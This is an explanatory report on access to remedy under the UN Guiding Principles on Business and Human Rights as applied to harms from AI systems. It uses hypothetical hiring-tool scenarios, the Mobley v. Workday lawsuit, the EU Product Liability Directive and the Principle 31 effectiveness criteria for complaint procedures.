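# Access to remedy under the UN Guiding Principles applied to AI harms

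## What the Guiding Principles say about remedy and how the UN applies them to AI

The 31 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (the Guiding Principles) set out what states and companies should do about harm that business activity does to people's rights. The last seven, on remedy, cover where a harmed person can complain, how the complaint should proceed and what should come of it. John Ruggie, a political scientist at Harvard, wrote the principles for the United Nations, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. They do not mention artificial intelligence, but UN bodies, chiefly the human rights office (OHCHR), have since applied them to harm from AI systems, such as a hiring model that ranks women below equally qualified men, or fraud-detection software that wrongly stops a family's benefits.

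### Origin and legal status

Human rights treaties bind states, but what they mean for companies was disputed for decades. In 2005 the UN Secretary-General gave Ruggie a mandate to clarify this. *Access to remedy in cases of business-related human rights abuse* (OHCHR, 2024), an interpretive guide, describes several years of research, consultations with governments, businesses and affected communities, and practical trials of the proposals. Ruggie presented the result, *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie, 2011), to the Human Rights Council, the UN's main intergovernmental body for human rights. The Council unanimously endorsed the principles in resolution 17/4 of 16 June 2011, according to the published edition (United Nations, 2011).

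Ruggie arranged the principles in three pillars. Pillar I is the duty of states to protect people against abuse by third parties, including companies. Pillar II is the responsibility of companies to respect human rights. Companies should adopt a policy and carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for their effects on human rights. Under Principle 22, they should also provide remedy or cooperate in it when they find they have caused or contributed to harm. Pillar III, access to remedy, consists of Principles 25 to 31.

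*The corporate responsibility to respect human rights* (OHCHR, 2011) states that the Guiding Principles "do not by themselves constitute a legally binding document". A clause in the Principles says that nothing in them creates new obligations under international law or weakens the obligations states already have. Those existing obligations are binding. Human rights law already requires states to protect people from abuse by companies, and in the foreword to the 2024 guide, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, traces the right to an effective remedy to the same body of law.

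The wording of Pillar III follows this division. Principle 25, on the state's basic duty, uses "must", while every later principle uses "should". Under Principle 28, states should only "consider ways" to help. So a person harmed by an AI system cannot sue a company for breaching the Guiding Principles. The claim has to rest on a national law, such as one on discrimination, data protection or defective products, which not every country has. The Principles can still influence court cases indirectly, since OHCHR notes that legislators and judges increasingly refer to them.

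### Grievance, mechanism, remedy

Pillar III uses "grievance" more broadly than everyday speech does. The official commentary to the United Nations' *Pillar 3* defines it as "a perceived injustice evoking an individual's or a group's sense of entitlement". The entitlement may come from a law, a contract, a promise, custom or a community's general notions of fairness. A job applicant who suspects that software ranked her down because of her age therefore has a grievance, even if she can't yet prove it and no statute covers her case.

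A grievance mechanism is any routine process through which people can raise a grievance about business-related human rights abuse and seek remedy. Examples include courts, labour tribunals, ombudsperson offices and company hotlines.

Remedy has a procedural and a substantive side. In the procedure, someone receives the complaint, hears both parties impartially and decides. The substance is what the person receives to counteract the harm or make it good. Either can exist without the other. A platform may answer every appeal against an automated account closure within a day but uphold all the closures, including wrongful ones. It may also quietly pay off one complainant without ever explaining what went wrong. The commentary lists the forms a substantive remedy can take. The AI examples given with them here are hypothetical.

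| Form of remedy | What it could look like after harm from an AI system |
|---|---|
| Apology | A benefits agency writes to a family that its fraud model wrongly flagged, and admits the error |
| Restitution | The agency reinstates the benefits and pays the arrears |
| Rehabilitation | A company pays for counselling for a person whom users of its image generator depicted in fake sexual pictures |
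| Financial compensation | A lender pays borrowers for the losses that a discriminatory credit model caused them |
| Non-financial compensation | A landlord whose screening software wrongly rejected a tenant offers a comparable flat |
| Punitive sanction | A regulator fines a firm that built a face-recognition database unlawfully |
| Injunction | A court orders a police force to stop using a system that misidentifies people |
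| Guarantee of non-repetition | A developer corrects a biased model and commits itself to outside testing before each new release |

These forms of remedy serve different purposes, and a victim may need several at once. A fine punishes the company and may deter others, but the money normally goes to the state. Restitution is fairly easy when the victim lost a payment but much harder when they lost a job that somebody else now holds.

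OHCHR also distinguishes remedy from accountability, which it understands as a company taking responsibility for its conduct, answering for it to the people affected, and facing consequences if the conduct fell short. Bad publicity can be a sort of accountability, but it does not repair the harm.

### Pillar III, principle by principle

Under Principle 25, the foundational principle on remedy, when business-related abuse occurs within a state's territory or jurisdiction, the state must take appropriate steps to ensure that the people affected have access to effective remedy. It can do this through courts, administration, legislation or other means. According to the United Nations commentary, states should also make sure that people know which mechanisms exist, how to use them and where to get financial or expert help.

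Principle 26 concerns courts, which the commentary places at the core of the remedy system. States should reduce the barriers that keep legitimate cases out of court. Legal barriers include rules on corporate groups that let a parent company escape responsibility for its subsidiary, and situations where claimants are denied justice where the harm occurred and cannot sue in the company's home country either. Practical barriers include the cost of a claim, the difficulty of finding a lawyer, prosecutors without the resources or expertise to investigate, and too few ways to combine many claims into one. The commentary attributes much of the problem to imbalances between the parties in money, information and expertise. This description also fits AI cases well, although Ruggie had none before him in 2011. A rejected borrower knows little beyond the outcome, while the lender and its software supplier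 have the model, the records and engineers who can interpret them.

Under Principle 27, states should provide non-judicial mechanisms alongside the courts, because courts cannot handle every case and not every claimant wants to go to court. These mechanisms include ombudsperson offices, government complaints offices, national human rights institutions and National Contact Points, which governments set up to handle complaints under the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) guidelines for multinational companies. They may mediate, adjudicate or do both. A state can fill a gap by widening an existing body's mandate or creating a new body. For AI, widening a mandate is probably quicker, since many countries already have an equality body and a data protection authority, and AI harms fall partly within the remit of each.

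Principle 28 covers grievance mechanisms outside the state. Some are run by companies, industry associations, or groups that include both companies and civil society organisations. Others are regional and international human rights bodies. According to the commentary, the first category may offer advantages in speed, cost and reach across borders. Cross-border reach matters when a model's developer is in one country and the people the model affects live in many others.

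Under Principle 29, the one addressed directly to companies, businesses should set up or take part in operational-level grievance mechanisms, which are complaint procedures that affected people can use without going elsewhere first. A complaint need not allege a human rights abuse. Ruggie wanted these procedures to catch concerns before they grew. He also wanted companies to use patterns in the complaints to inform their due diligence and find systemic faults. Companies should not use the procedures to undermine trade unions or to block access to courts and other mechanisms.

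Under Principle 30, industry bodies and other collaborative initiatives that adopt human rights-related standards should also ensure that people can complain when members break their commitments. According to the commentary, an initiative without a complaint mechanism may lose legitimacy. A voluntary industry code on responsible AI would fall under this principle if it drew on human rights standards. Principle 31, the last in the pillar, sets out eight criteria for judging whether a non-judicial mechanism is effective.

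OHCHR started its Accountability and Remedy Project in 2014 because observers had reported serious deficiencies in how many states and companies carried out the remedy pillar. Those reports came before AI systems were used on a large scale in hiring, lending and welfare, so the UN was applying the remedy pillar to AI when its implementation had already been criticized.

### B-Tech and the "remedy ecosystem"

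The UN's work on applying the Guiding Principles to technology companies began with B-Tech, an OHCHR project that published four papers on remedy in 2021. The paper on basic concepts, OHCHR B-Tech's *Access to remedy and the technology sector* (2021), mainly argues that the Guiding Principles already offer a credible framework for harm from technology. It also distinguishes between causing a harm, contributing to it and being directly linked to it, because a company's share in the remedy depends on which applies. Another of its main points is that the affected people are the best judges of whether a remedy is effective. A company therefore cannot show that its remedies are effective just by counting the tickets it has closed.

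B-Tech's paper on the perspectives and needs of affected people names "algorithmic discrimination" in the job market, criminal justice and public services. B-Tech reports that people with complaints about technology have serious difficulty finding the right mechanism, partly because the technology is complicated and partly because so many companies are involved in a single product. Its main claim is that people are more likely to trust and use mechanisms designed around their needs. Nobody should have to phrase a complaint in legal or human rights terms, and some form of independent review makes a mechanism considerably more credible.

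OHCHR B-Tech's *Designing and implementing effective company-based grievance mechanisms* (2021) argues that a company that recognises a complaint and responds to it directly will, in many cases, offer the quickest route to an effective remedy. That is plausible for a wrongly closed account, which the company can reopen the same day, but less plausible for a complaint about the business model, because the company would be judging its own source of revenue.

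The most distinctive idea in the four papers is the "remedy ecosystem", OHCHR B-Tech's term for all the bodies that can contribute to a remedy: courts, regulators, equality and data protection bodies, human rights institutions, mediators, civil society groups and the companies themselves. B-Tech mainly argues that states should design and assess these bodies as a system. Each body should consider how its work interacts with the others' work, and all of them should try to make the system less fragmented and easier to navigate.

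When a screening model rejects a man for a job, the employer can have a person review his application. A data protection authority may be able to obtain the records of the decision, an equality body can ask whether the model disadvantages people like him, and a court can award damages. Each can provide part of the remedy, but he may not know that any of them exists. The ecosystem approach describes this problem accurately, but it relies on each body to look beyond its own mandate, and the Guiding Principles give nobody the power to make them do so. B-Tech does put states at the centre as the ultimate guarantors of human rights, with effective courts as a critical element, so the result depends on how willing and able each state is to act.

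### From the papers to the Human Rights Council

In 2021 the Council asked OHCHR to consult experts on how the Guiding Principles apply to technology companies. OHCHR published the resulting report, *The practical application of the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (A/HRC/50/56), in 2022 and acknowledged that the B-Tech papers informed much of its substance. OHCHR confirmed that Pillar III covers harm from the way companies develop, implement and use technology, so it can apply to both the developer of an AI system and the organisation that deploys it.

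In its report, OHCHR wrote that a company should engage in remedial action if harm has occurred "in connection with" its activities, products or services, and cited Principle 22. That wording is broader than Principle 22, which covers only companies that have caused or contributed to a harm. The difference matters for a developer whose model somebody else misuses, because the harm could be connected to the developer's product even if the developer did not cause or contribute to it.

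The report also found that companies kept going back to the same few civil society organisations for advice and wore them out. Many companies had no direct relationship with the groups most at risk, especially in the global South. There was so little public information about how technology companies conducted due diligence that outsiders could hardly judge whether it worked.

The focus turned to AI three years later, when OHCHR held an expert consultation in Geneva on 29 November 2024. Its programme, the United Nations' *Expert Consultation on the practical application of the UNGPs to the activities* (2024), places it under a 2023 Council resolution. A second report on technology companies (A/HRC/59/32) followed at the Council's June–July 2025 session. According to *United Nations*, a summary by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, the report concentrates on AI and on how states,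 and the companies that design, develop and implement AI systems, can apply the Guiding Principles. At the same session, the UN's expert Working Group on business and human rights presented *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), which covers organisations that buy and use AI.

On 6 October 2026 the Council adopted resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution devoted solely to AI and human rights. Thirteen states from four regions sponsored the text, and it passed without a vote. In the preamble the Council cites the Guiding Principles and affirms the need to promote "access to effective remedies", the last item in a list that also includes transparency, accountability and human oversight. It also calls for due diligence and impact assessments. In the operative paragraphs it asks states to take appropriate measures against the negative effects of AI on human rights.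 The international lawyer Yuval Shany analyses the resolution in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*.

The phrase on remedies commits states to very little because it is in the preamble, which gives the background to the resolution, and Council resolutions do not bind states in any case. OHCHR had been more concrete in June 2026, when it recommended a right to contest AI-assisted decisions, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*.

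Shany welcomes the resolution but finds that it "falls short in several ways". *HRC63* (2026), published by the Geneva-based International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), lists the gaps that civil society organisations see. They regret that the Council said too little about AI-enabled surveillance and about freedom of assembly and association, and they wanted stronger language on how AI amplifies harm to historically marginalised groups. This last gap matters for remedy because, according to the commentary to Principle 26, people from such groups often face extra obstacles in reaching a court, using it and benefiting from the outcome. The people an AI system is most likely to harm may therefore also be the least able to complain.

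B-Tech has moved towards prevention. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* describes later papers that include a taxonomy of human rights harms and an overview of company practice, and the guide B-Tech was preparing in 2026 concerns due diligence on products. Such a guide could help complainants indirectly, because a developer that has assessed its product properly will have a record of the harms it foresaw, and a victim who can obtain that record has evidence. But due diligence is meant to prevent harm, not to get victims the money they are owed or restore their accounts. B-Tech's four papers devoted to remedy date from 2021, before the public release of ChatGPT, when the typical technology complaint concerned a social media platform that ran its own software and answered to its own users. With an AI product, one company often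 builds the model, another adapts it and a third puts it to use, and the person harmed may not be a customer of any of them.

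## Which company owes a remedy, and who must prove the harm

Under the Guiding Principles, the responsibilities of a company involved in an AI harm depend on whether it caused the harm, contributed to it or is directly linked to it. Ruggie introduced these three relations in Principle 13 and set out their consequences in Principles 19 and 22.

### Cause, contribute, directly linked

A company causes a harm when its own activities bring it about. It contributes when its activities help bring about the harm with or through another party, for instance by supplying the means or an incentive. It is directly linked when it has neither caused nor contributed to the harm, but a business relationship connects the harm to its operations, products or services. The commentary to Principle 13 counts omissions as activities, so a company can contribute by failing to act. It also defines business relationships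 to include those with partners, companies anywhere in the value chain, and state bodies directly linked to the company's business.

| Relation | Stopping the harm (Principle 19) | Repairing the harm (Principle 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Stop or prevent it | Provide a remedy or cooperate in one |
| Contribute | Stop the contribution, and use leverage over others to reduce whatever harm remains | Provide a remedy or cooperate in one |
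| Directly linked | Use leverage, try to gain more if it is too weak, and consider ending the relationship if that fails | No duty to provide a remedy, though the company may help |

Leverage is the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is causing harm. A linked company does not have to end the relationship immediately. It should consider how severe the abuse is, how much it depends on the relationship, and whether ending it would hurt people. If the company stays while the abuse continues, it should be able to show what it is doing to address the abuse and accept the reputational, financial or legal consequences of staying.

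The last column of the table follows the text of Principle 22, not OHCHR's broader 2022 wording. A weakness of Principle 22 is that it applies where companies "identify" that they have caused or contributed to a harm, so the company that would have to provide the remedy makes the first judgment. The company need not be at fault, however. According to the commentary, even a company with the best policies may cause a harm it did not foresee, and it should then take an active part in the remedy. National law determines separately whether the company is legally liable.

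### A hiring tool with three companies behind it

Suppose a supermarket chain screens job applicants with a tool it rents from a software vendor. The vendor built the tool on a general-purpose language model, which a third company, the developer, sells to many businesses. The tool gives low scores to people with gaps in their employment history, many of whom are women who stopped work to look after children. The chain rejects everyone below a cut-off score without reading their applications.

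The chain causes the harm, because it chose the cut-off and turned the women away. The vendor contributes to the harm, because it designed the scoring and sold it for this use. The developer is directly linked to the harm, as long as it did not promote the model for hiring and had no reason to expect the problem. The women should therefore get a remedy from the chain and the vendor, perhaps a fresh review of their applications, or compensation if the jobs have gone. The developer should use its leverage, for example by giving the vendor access to the model only if it tests for this effect. One could also argue that the chain and the vendor both contribute, since neither would have produced the harm alone. That would make little difference to the women, because causing harm and contributing to it both lead to a remedy.

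A year earlier, researchers told the developer that its model marked down career gaps and that vendors were using it for hiring. If the developer ignored the warning, its omission counts as an activity, and it has probably moved from being linked to the harm to contributing to it. If it promptly corrected the model, or told its customers and restricted the model's use in hiring, it is probably still only linked to the harm.

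The vendor's own tests had revealed the disadvantage to women, and it hid the results from the chain. This makes the vendor's conduct much worse, but it still counts as contributing to the harm, as it did before. The chain is still responsible too, since a company can cause harm without knowing it. The chain would have a good argument that the vendor should bear most of the cost, but the Principles contain no formula for dividing it. If the chain never asked for test results, its own due diligence was also poor.

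*The model's weights are public.* Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's help. The vendor downloaded them without signing a contract, and the developer may not know that the vendor exists. It is therefore debatable whether the two have a business relationship, although the term "value chain" is broad enough to include one. If they do, the developer is still linked to the harm but has very little leverage, since it cannot cut off access or force an update. It can publish a warning and correct the next version. But releasing the weights was the developer's own act, and if it knew about the bias and did not disclose it, it contributed to the harm.

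### A vendor in court: *Mobley v. Workday*

A federal court in California is considering a similar question about a real vendor. Workday sells human resources software, including tools that screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's platform and that all of them rejected him, once less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Workday's defence is that it only supplies software and its customers make the decisions. Mobley's claims rest on US discrimination law, not the Guiding Principles, but a vendor could raise the same defence under Principle 22.

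Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it, according to the case history in Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Her second ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), allowed part of the case to proceed. US discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin held that when employers delegate a traditional function, such as rejecting applicants, to a vendor, the vendor can be liable as their agent. She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, and she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

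At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday about a vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. Lin concluded that without liability for agents, apparently nobody would be liable. Her example is close to the case of the vendor that hid its test results, and her answer also puts responsibility on the company that knew.

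The legal test still differs from the one in the Principles. Agency depends on whether the employer delegated part of its hiring to the vendor, while contribution depends on whether the vendor's own activities helped produce the harm. The developer of an underlying model would be harder to hold liable as an agent, because the employer may have delegated nothing to it. Under the Principles, the developer would normally be at least directly linked to the harm. However, a court can order an agent to pay damages, whereas nobody can enforce Principle 22.

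In 2024, Lin ruled only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could support a claim. In May 2025, she preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, describes her June 2026 ruling that California law could cover applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment history.

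More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to dissolve it and to reject nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### Can each company point to the next?

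Under the Principles, a company that contributes to a harm owes a remedy, while one that is only directly linked to it does not. Yet the Principles do not specify how much involvement amounts to a contribution. One objection is that this line is too vague to stop companies from passing responsibility along the supply chain. The supermarket, the vendor and the developer could each offer a partly true defence. The supermarket could say that it trusted the vendor, the vendor could say that the supermarket made the decision, and the developer could say that it sold a general model to thousands of customers.

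OHCHR B-Tech's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) recommends that companies examine and adapt their own practices and press business partners to act responsibly. Companies in the third category, those only linked to a harm, are therefore still expected to act, but these steps do not compensate the people already harmed.

In its 2022 report to the UN Human Rights Council, OHCHR counted design, development, marketing, sale, licensing and deployment among a technology company's "own activities". A vendor can therefore hardly argue that it only supplied software, because it can contribute to harm by designing and selling that software. But every developer designs and licenses its products. If that were enough to establish contribution, almost no AI company would ever be merely linked to a harm, so some other criterion has to separate careful developers from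 careless ones.

In a 2017 comment on how the Principles apply to banks, Ruggie described a continuum on which a company's position depends on how far it enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, whether it knew or should have known about it, and the quality of its efforts to reduce it. OHCHR advised the same year that a bank could contribute to a harm linked to a client if it learns of the harm and fails over time to take reasonable steps. This supports treating a developer that was warned of a harm as a contributor. The continuum is sensible guidance for a company assessing itself honestly, but one that wants to avoid paying can still dispute every factor.

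Companies and public bodies often do resist, as Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, show. They analysed 43 cases in which people made specific demands of an organisation that built, used or governed an AI system, drawing on news reports, court documents and official statements. They found six kinds of resistance:

| What the organisation does | Example from the study |
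|---|---|
| Denies responsibility | Air Canada called its chatbot a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions |
| Denies or plays down the harm | An executive at NEDA, a US eating disorders organisation, accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
| Restricts who can complain, or where | Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because it was based in New York |
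| Defends the algorithm | Arkansas officials called a system that cut many disabled people's home care "much more objective" than human assessors |
| Keeps the evidence secret | Idaho claimed that its formula for Medicaid care budgets was a trade secret |
| Concedes a little, or delays | Idaho had still not fully replaced the formula years after a court-ordered change in 2017 |

Pi and colleagues count Workday under the first kind and write that the court "ultimately rejected" its argument, which overstates a ruling on the pleadings. They also chose well-documented public disputes, so the study does not show how often organisations resist or quietly settle complaints. Some organisations gave way quickly. Disputes over the British government's grading algorithm for school exams and Stanford University's algorithm for allocating COVID-19 vaccines ended within a year. In those cases the harm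 was obvious, a specific decision had produced it, and an easy alternative was available. People tended to obtain some remedy when they could document the harm and trace it to an identifiable organisation, which is often the hardest part of an AI claim.

### Why proof is hard

A rejected applicant has to show that the tool processed her application, that it disadvantages a group she belongs to, and that it caused her rejection, rather than a recruiter or stronger competing applicants. The employer and the vendor hold nearly all the evidence. Many applicants do not know that an employer uses AI, which experts told Reuters may be one reason there are so few lawsuits, according to Claims Journal.

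Workday's November filings illustrate each of these difficulties, though they present only one side's arguments. The company says "there is no evidence" that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of people in the collective. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it. Applicants described the same result, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, an applicant cannot tell from the outcome whether the software affected it.

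Secrecy can make harm harder to prove. Pi and colleagues recount that teachers in Houston at first could not examine the proprietary model that rated their work, and that the insurer UnitedHealth tried to limit what plaintiffs in a class action could see of an algorithm. In the Idaho case, the people whose care budgets the state had cut got around the trade-secret claim by arguing that they had had no meaningful chance to challenge the cuts, so they did not have to prove how the formula worked.

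In its 2025 report on AI procurement and deployment, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights proposed a more general solution, shifting the burden of proof to businesses and authorities. In the supermarket example, the chain and the vendor would have to show that the tool did not put the women at an unfair disadvantage. They are far better placed to do so, because they can run the tool on test applications and examine past scores. They would also have a reason to keep good records, since a missing log would count against them. How well the shift worked would depend largely on what the applicant had to show first. If a bare rejection were enough, employers could face many weak claims, but if she first needed statistics on other applicants, the shift would hardly help her. The proposal is a recommendation, so it has no effect in court until a legislature adopts it.

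### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has eased the burden for some claims. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Several presumptions then help her:

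| What happened or what the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose the relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
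| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one matters most for AI. A patient who received an overdose from an AI-controlled insulin pump would not have to explain how the model arrived at the dose if she could show that a defect was likely and that it probably caused her injury.

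The Directive is also firmer than the Guiding Principles on supply chains. The manufacturer of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, and a developer's model can be such a component. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide it among themselves. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, so a developer that releases its model weights on those terms may not be liable, but a company that builds them into a commercial product can still be.

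But the Directive covers only some kinds of damage: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. According to its recitals, discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not by themselves create liability. The women the supermarket rejected would get nothing under it for losing the chance of a job, and neither would a family whose benefits a fraud model had stopped, unless they had also suffered damage it covers.

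The women would have to use discrimination law instead. Since 2000, EU equality directives have shifted part of the burden of proof. Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. She still has to find those first facts, and the vendor or the employer may be the only one who has them. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with this kind of problem, and gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of a claim it would make easier. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

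## What makes a complaint procedure effective, tested on AI

Few rejected applicants can pay a lawyer or spend years in court, as Derek Mobley has, so for many the only realistic route is a complaint procedure outside the courts. Principle 31 sets seven criteria for every such procedure, whether a state or a company runs it: legitimacy, accessibility, predictability, equity, transparency, compatibility with human rights, and continuous learning. An eighth, engagement and dialogue, is meant for operational-level mechanisms, which companies run or join.

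In its 2024 guide, OHCHR describes the criteria as "a floor, not a ceiling" and warns operators against picking the easiest ones. It also holds that a company that neither has an effective mechanism of its own nor takes part in someone else's cannot claim to respect human rights as the Guiding Principles expect, though no legal penalty follows.

### The criteria applied to a hiring tool

Suppose the supermarket chain opens a complaint procedure for applicants whom its screening tool rejected.

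A legitimate mechanism gives people good reason to trust it. According to OHCHR, it must be independent enough of whoever the complaint is about, guard against conflicts of interest, and have qualified staff. The manager who bought the tool should therefore not decide whether it treated an applicant fairly. Finding qualified staff is harder, because the people who best understand the scoring probably work for the vendor, which has its own reasons to defend the tool. The chain would need an outside specialist, at least for complaints about the tool itself.

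A mechanism is accessible only if people know it exists, know how to use it and can take part. An applicant who gets a standard rejection email doesn't know that software scored her. The email should include that fact and a link to the procedure, and the chain should not ask her to prove that the tool caused the result. OHCHR also recommends flexible time limits, because abuse can take a long time to become apparent. Bias in a scoring tool may emerge only when researchers compare thousands of results, perhaps a year after the rejection. Fear of retaliation can also deter people from complaining. If many employers in a region use the same vendor, an applicant may worry that her complaint will count against her with the next employer.

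A predictable procedure has published steps, realistic time frames and a clear account of the possible outcomes, and it treats similar cases alike. Treating cases alike is difficult if the vendor updates the model between two complaints, because the same application may then get a different score. The chain should keep the score, the cut-off and the model version for each application and judge the complaint on those records. The procedure also has to be quick, because a decision after three months is of little use if the chain fills the job in two weeks.

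A mechanism is equitable if complainants have reasonable access to the information, advice and expertise they need to take part on "fair, informed and respectful terms". The applicant would need her score, the main factors behind it, the cut-off and any tests of how the tool treats women. OHCHR adds that both sides should be able to comment on the evidence before a decision, and that the mechanism should give its reasons. The vendor may object that its scoring is a trade secret. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights recommends requiring documentation that supports explanations at the time of purchase, and would put algorithmic transparency ahead of trade secrets, especially where the risk to human rights is high. A chain whose contract does not require this documentation may be unable to run an equitable procedure.

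Transparency means regularly telling the complainant how her case is going and giving the public enough information to judge whether the procedure works. OHCHR suggests publishing the number and types of complaints, the reasons for any rejections, the outcomes, the average duration and how satisfied complainants were. Bare totals may make people doubt the company's commitment. For AI, the chain should also break the figures down by system. If 850 of the 900 complaints it resolved concerned late interview emails, people could learn very little about the tool from the total.

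To be rights-compatible, a complaint procedure must produce outcomes that accord with internationally recognised human rights, even if the complainant never mentioned rights. Running her application through the same tool again would only repeat the discrimination, and an explanation alone would not restore the chance she lost. OHCHR recommends asking the people affected what remedy they need and checking that it does no further harm. A correction that ignored career gaps only for parents would still leave people who had been ill at a disadvantage.

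A mechanism is a source of continuous learning if its operator uses complaints to improve the procedure and prevent further harm. This probably matters more for complaints about AI than for most others, because the tool scored every applicant the same way. A store manager who insults an applicant may harm only that applicant. But if a complaint reveals that the tool marks down career gaps, the chain has probably rejected many other women for the same reason, and it should look for them instead of waiting for each to complain. It should also warn the vendor, which can then warn its other customers.

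Engagement means consulting the people affected about the design and performance of the procedure, and dialogue means working out a solution with them. OHCHR refers to research suggesting that the quality of engagement at the design stage matters most to whether people will trust and use a mechanism. Rejected applicants are hard to consult, since they don't know one another and share no workplace. The chain could consult organisations that know their situation, such as groups for working parents. Through dialogue, a mediator can help an applicant and a recruiter agree on a new interview, but someone has to test the tool to find out whether it disadvantages women.

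### Judging a procedure from outside: Accenture and OpenAI

The Working Group's 2025 report presents the AI-specific grievance procedures of Accenture, a consulting and technology services company, as good practice. Staff and other stakeholders can use them to raise concerns about how the company deploys AI, including its effects on human rights. According to the Working Group, the procedures ensure that Accenture recognises potential harm early and addresses it effectively.

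The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The Working Group cites only a submission from a third party, Hakakire Legal Consult, and the submission doesn't include the number of complaints, time frames or outcomes. Its description of the procedure suggests that it is accessible, at least to employees, but doesn't give enough detail to judge whether complainants see the evidence, who decides, or whether anyone has received a remedy.

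OpenAI's terms of use, effective December 2024, let users appeal to its support team if they believe the company suspended or closed their account by mistake. Reopening the account would remedy that harm. But if ChatGPT gives a user false and damaging information about another person, the appeal does not help that person, who may have no account and wants a correction. She needs a separate way to report the harm. A company can therefore have an accessible procedure for its customers and still leave out other people its system affects.

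An outsider can check some of the criteria from published information, but seldom the whole of any one:

| Criterion | What published information can reveal | What it takes to judge the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Who runs the procedure and who decides | Whether the people affected trust it |
| Accessible | Who may complain, how and in which languages | Whether people who suffered harm know about it |
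| Predictable | Steps, time frames and possible outcomes | Whether the company keeps to them |
| Equitable | Rules on evidence, advice and appeals | What complainants actually received |
| Transparent | Figures on complaints and outcomes | Whether complainants got regular updates |
| Rights-compatible | The kinds of remedy on offer | Individual outcomes, and what complainants think of them |
| Continuous learning | Changes the company says it made | Internal records that connect the changes to complaints |
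| Engagement and dialogue | Which groups the company consulted | Whether their views changed anything |

OHCHR considers the views of affected people fundamental to assessing every criterion. A company's website can therefore be enough to establish that a procedure is defective, for instance because it excludes people without an account, but it is not enough to establish that the procedure works.

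### What the UN Working Group found

Apart from the Accenture example, the Working Group is mostly critical of the state of remedy. It finds that remedy depends on transparency, and that people need notice before and after an organisation deploys an AI system. Without notice, they may struggle to understand how the system affects their rights. The Working Group cites Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making as an example of a rule requiring it.

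Companies and states also know too little about the AI they use themselves, which is a practical problem for any complaint procedure. An employer that does not know which of its software packages contain AI cannot tell an applicant whether AI scored her.

The Working Group also finds that harm from AI is hard to document and quantify, which is one reason it wants to shift the burden of proof. Existing mechanisms often lack adequate resources and enforcement powers. A few states have set up specialised digital rights units within their human rights institutions to handle complaints about AI. Companies can adapt their existing procedures. Consultation participants repeatedly told the Working Group that a way to request human review of AI decisions could be valuable.

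The report drew on over 75 written submissions, along with interviews and consultations. These offer a broad range of informed opinion but don't measure how often people lack notice or how often their complaints fail. The Working Group also concentrated on organisations that buy and use AI without developing it, and mostly on narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. Its findings therefore fit the supermarket's screening tool well but are less helpful for complaints to a company such as OpenAI, whose general-purpose models can cause harm in almost any field.

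### State routes in the UK and the EU

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached similar conclusions in September 2026. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), draws on more than 70 written submissions and ten oral evidence sessions. The committee found the law "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some AI harms, but no single body coordinates them, and gaps in the system will leave some people without redress. The committee also found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to prevent harm.

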